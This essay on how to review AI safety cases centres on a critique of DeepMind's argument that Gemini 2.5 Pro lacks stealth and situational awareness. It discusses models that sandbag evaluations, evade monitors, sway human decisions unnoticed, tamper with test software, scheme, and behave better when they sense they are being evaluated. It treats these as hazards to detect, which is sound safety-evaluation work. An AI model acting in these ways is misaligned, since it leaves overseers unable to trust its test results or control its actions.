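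Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness would fail DeepMind's eleven tests 95% of the time, and a model with a kind of awareness that the tests mostly miss would fail them 60% of the time. The measure is then 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. If someone was 80% sure beforehand that the model lacked awareness, the failures would raise that to only 86%.

A narrower claim is that the model can't reliably get round restrictions like those in the tests. A model that could do this might fail only 20% of the time. The measure then rises to 0.65, and the same starting probability of 80% rises to 95%. The same results can therefore be good evidence for a modest claim even when they are poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

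These figures are invented, but the reviewers found the same pattern. They found moderate support for the claims that the model did poorly on the stealth and awareness tests, but only weak support for the claims about deployment. They gave no numbers because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

Some of the reviewers' reasons apply to many safety cases. Nine of the eleven awareness tests rely on the same idea, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each independent test caught half of the models that have the ability, eleven tests would together miss about one capable model in 2,000, while three would miss one in eight. A model can also score low for reasons other than lacking the ability. For example, one of the stealth tests requires long-term planning, so a stealthy model that plans badly would fail it.

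The reviewers relied most on the tests of covering tracks and evading a monitor. They were less sure how to interpret two other tests, one in which models swayed human decisions and one about patterns of oversight. One part of the review treats these results as little evidence about stealth either way, and another treats them as weak evidence that the model has it. Only the second reading counts against DeepMind's claim. Which reading is right may depend on whether swaying a decision unnoticed counts as stealth or just persuasion, which the case should have settled before the tests.

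A reviewer should also ask about results that the case leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to be that it passed N in succession with no other failures. A developer that reports 300 clean runs should state that there were no other runs, or describe what happened in them.

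The two reviewers who weighed DeepMind's evidence found that doing so made them look at it from new angles, but that the results were not directly useful. They recommend the exercise if there is time. For a case about absence, it is probably worth making time to ask at least how often a model with the hazard would have produced the same evidence.

### Build the best opposing case

A counter-case is an argument that the developer's claim is false or, more modestly, that the developer has not established it. One strong defeater is enough for it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write the counter-case. They advise starting from the developer's case, since a completely separate counter-case might raise objections that are irrelevant to it.

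One of the three arguments the reviewers built is that the tests can't support the conclusion. It includes the problems of sandbagging and repetition, along with a general objection to testing. In other industries, a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish this by testing behaviour alone. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion trials without a failure.

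Another counter-case concerns human oversight. AI systems work faster than their human reviewers, produce more than those reviewers can read, and may all make the same mistake because they share the same weights. Reviewers also get tired, ignore frequent alarms and trust systems that have worked well before. If AI helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI.

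The remaining counter-case is that a developer can't justify deployment with model tests alone, and also needs evidence about how the company works. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next if nobody controls what changes between them. A model in use inside the company might tamper with the test software. Commercial pressure might also lead managers to overrule the people responsible for safety.

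The one-in-a-billion objection is correct, but it would defeat any safety case based only on tests of behaviour, however good the tests are. It therefore gives reviewers a reason to ask for other kinds of evidence, but doesn't help them judge how good DeepMind's tests were. The complaint that nine tests repeat one idea is more useful to DeepMind, which could respond by writing different tests.

### State which standard the case meets

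The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's case "does not yet justify its conclusion in the strong form stated". They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. Their main findings affect the case in different ways:

| Finding | Part of the case it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have sandbagged | All the test results | Undercuts the evidence |
| Nine of eleven awareness tests are alike | The step from failed tests to a missing ability | Undercuts the evidence |
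| The tests mainly examined the language model alone | The step from the model to the deployed system | Undercuts the evidence |
| Models swayed 35–56% of human decisions unnoticed | The claim that the model lacks stealth | May contradict the claim, but only weakly |
| CrowdStrike's staff caused severe harm by accident | The premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot do so | Contradicts the premise |
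| An employee's mistake could let a model cause harm without stealth or awareness | The premise that harm requires both | Contradicts the premise, if the route is realistic |

None of these findings contradicts the main claim directly. If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. The developer can often repair undercut evidence with better tests, but if a premise is false, it has to narrow the claim or find another argument.

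The claim easily meets the weak standard, since nothing in the review makes it improbable that Gemini 2.5 Pro was harmless. Under the strong standard, the result depends on how much the claim covers. There is fairly good reason to believe that the model could not reliably do the test tasks, and some reason, though not much, to believe that it lacked the abilities needed for scheming. The case gives very little reason to believe the main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm by any route.

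DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review does not report any comments. The company could fairly point out that it had raised half of the defeaters itself and that the reviewers had no access to its internal documents. Some of the missing material, such as a full analysis of hazards, may exist. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for a clearly structured argument and for publishing its tests, and said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But reviewers can only judge the argument the developer provides. If DeepMind has stronger evidence, it should at least state in the case that the evidence exists and what it supports.

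### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues cite her among the critics of safety cases.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) takes up her criticism and proposes basing the argument on work that engineers did to find hazards. One technique for finding them is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. Because the engineers were looking for hazards when they collected this evidence, they had less reason to favour signs that the system was safe.

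Bloomfield and Rushby propose counter-cases to address this problem. They also consider outside reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually review only occasionally, and mostly when the case is nearly finished. By then the developer may have a release date to meet. A team that argues the counter-case from the beginning can influence the design of the tests.

The review of DeepMind's case partly supports this reply. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe, and found counterexamples that DeepMind's paper had not addressed. However, they report that many of their eventual concerns were evident on first reading, before they had built any counter-case. One review can't show how much the counter-cases added.

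Counter-cases have a bias too, because people who set out to break an argument may be too easily satisfied with their objections. The reviewers' use of Knight Capital, which did not meet their own definition of severe harm, may be an example. A counter-case also needs only one strong objection to succeed, and the reviewers' counter-case about the tests has six parts. If each part had an independent 30% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 88%. A reviewer should therefore weigh the evidence for a counter-case as strictly as the evidence for the safety case, and say how strong each objection is by itself.

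Criticism is also easier to give when it doesn't fall on individuals. The reviewers recommend that a safety case used for deployment name the company as its author, rather than the employees who wrote it, because the company takes responsibility for the release.

### Starting from the hazards

A reviewer can also ask whether the developer considered safety throughout the system's design. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that many AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it shortly before release. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are one step among many.

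In the method they recommend, the developer first describes the system and its setting and identifies the hazards. It removes the hazards it can and makes the others less likely or less severe. It then records the risk that remains, and whoever is responsible either accepts that risk or pays for more work. The developer explains and justifies these decisions in the safety argument and keeps the argument up to date until the system goes out of use.

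One of their examples is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove all of it because the training data is too large to clean completely, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Since that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training with human feedback may also make the model more likely to flatter users, and the developer has to decide whether to accept that.

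This method can supply a kind of positive reason that DeepMind's case lacked. A reviewer using it would ask what DeepMind had done during training to make scheming less likely, and who had accepted the remaining risk. The reviewers ask for similar evidence in their counter-case about the company.

The developer still has to show that each measure worked. Feakins and colleagues cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. But the same two organisations reported that signs of evaluation awareness can increase during training, so bad behaviour may fall less in real use than on tests. Feakins and colleagues are also too harsh on searches with high detection power, which can give good reason to believe that a hazard is absent whatever the developer did earlier.

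Clymer and colleagues recommend "risk cases" alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of this form of opposing case. They note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases. This is a reason to be careful about making them a formal requirement, but it is a weaker objection to asking a few reviewers to write down the best argument against a particular claim.

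### Signs that a weak claim is presented as a strong one

- The case says that nobody has found the hazard, but not how likely the search was to find it. Gohar and colleagues call this arguing from ignorance, as when someone concludes that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault.
- The headline claim is broader or more certain than the argument below it.
- The case gives the number of tests, but many of them test the same thing.
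- The evidence comes from an earlier version or from the model alone, while the claim covers the current system with its tools and memory.
- The developer lists sandbagging or poor elicitation as a limitation, then uses the test results as if it had solved the problem.
- The case reports the clean runs and doesn't say whether there were others.
- A precise probability appears without an explanation of where it came from.
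- Nobody outside the team that wrote the case has tried to argue the opposite.
- The developer can't name a result that would make it withdraw the claim.
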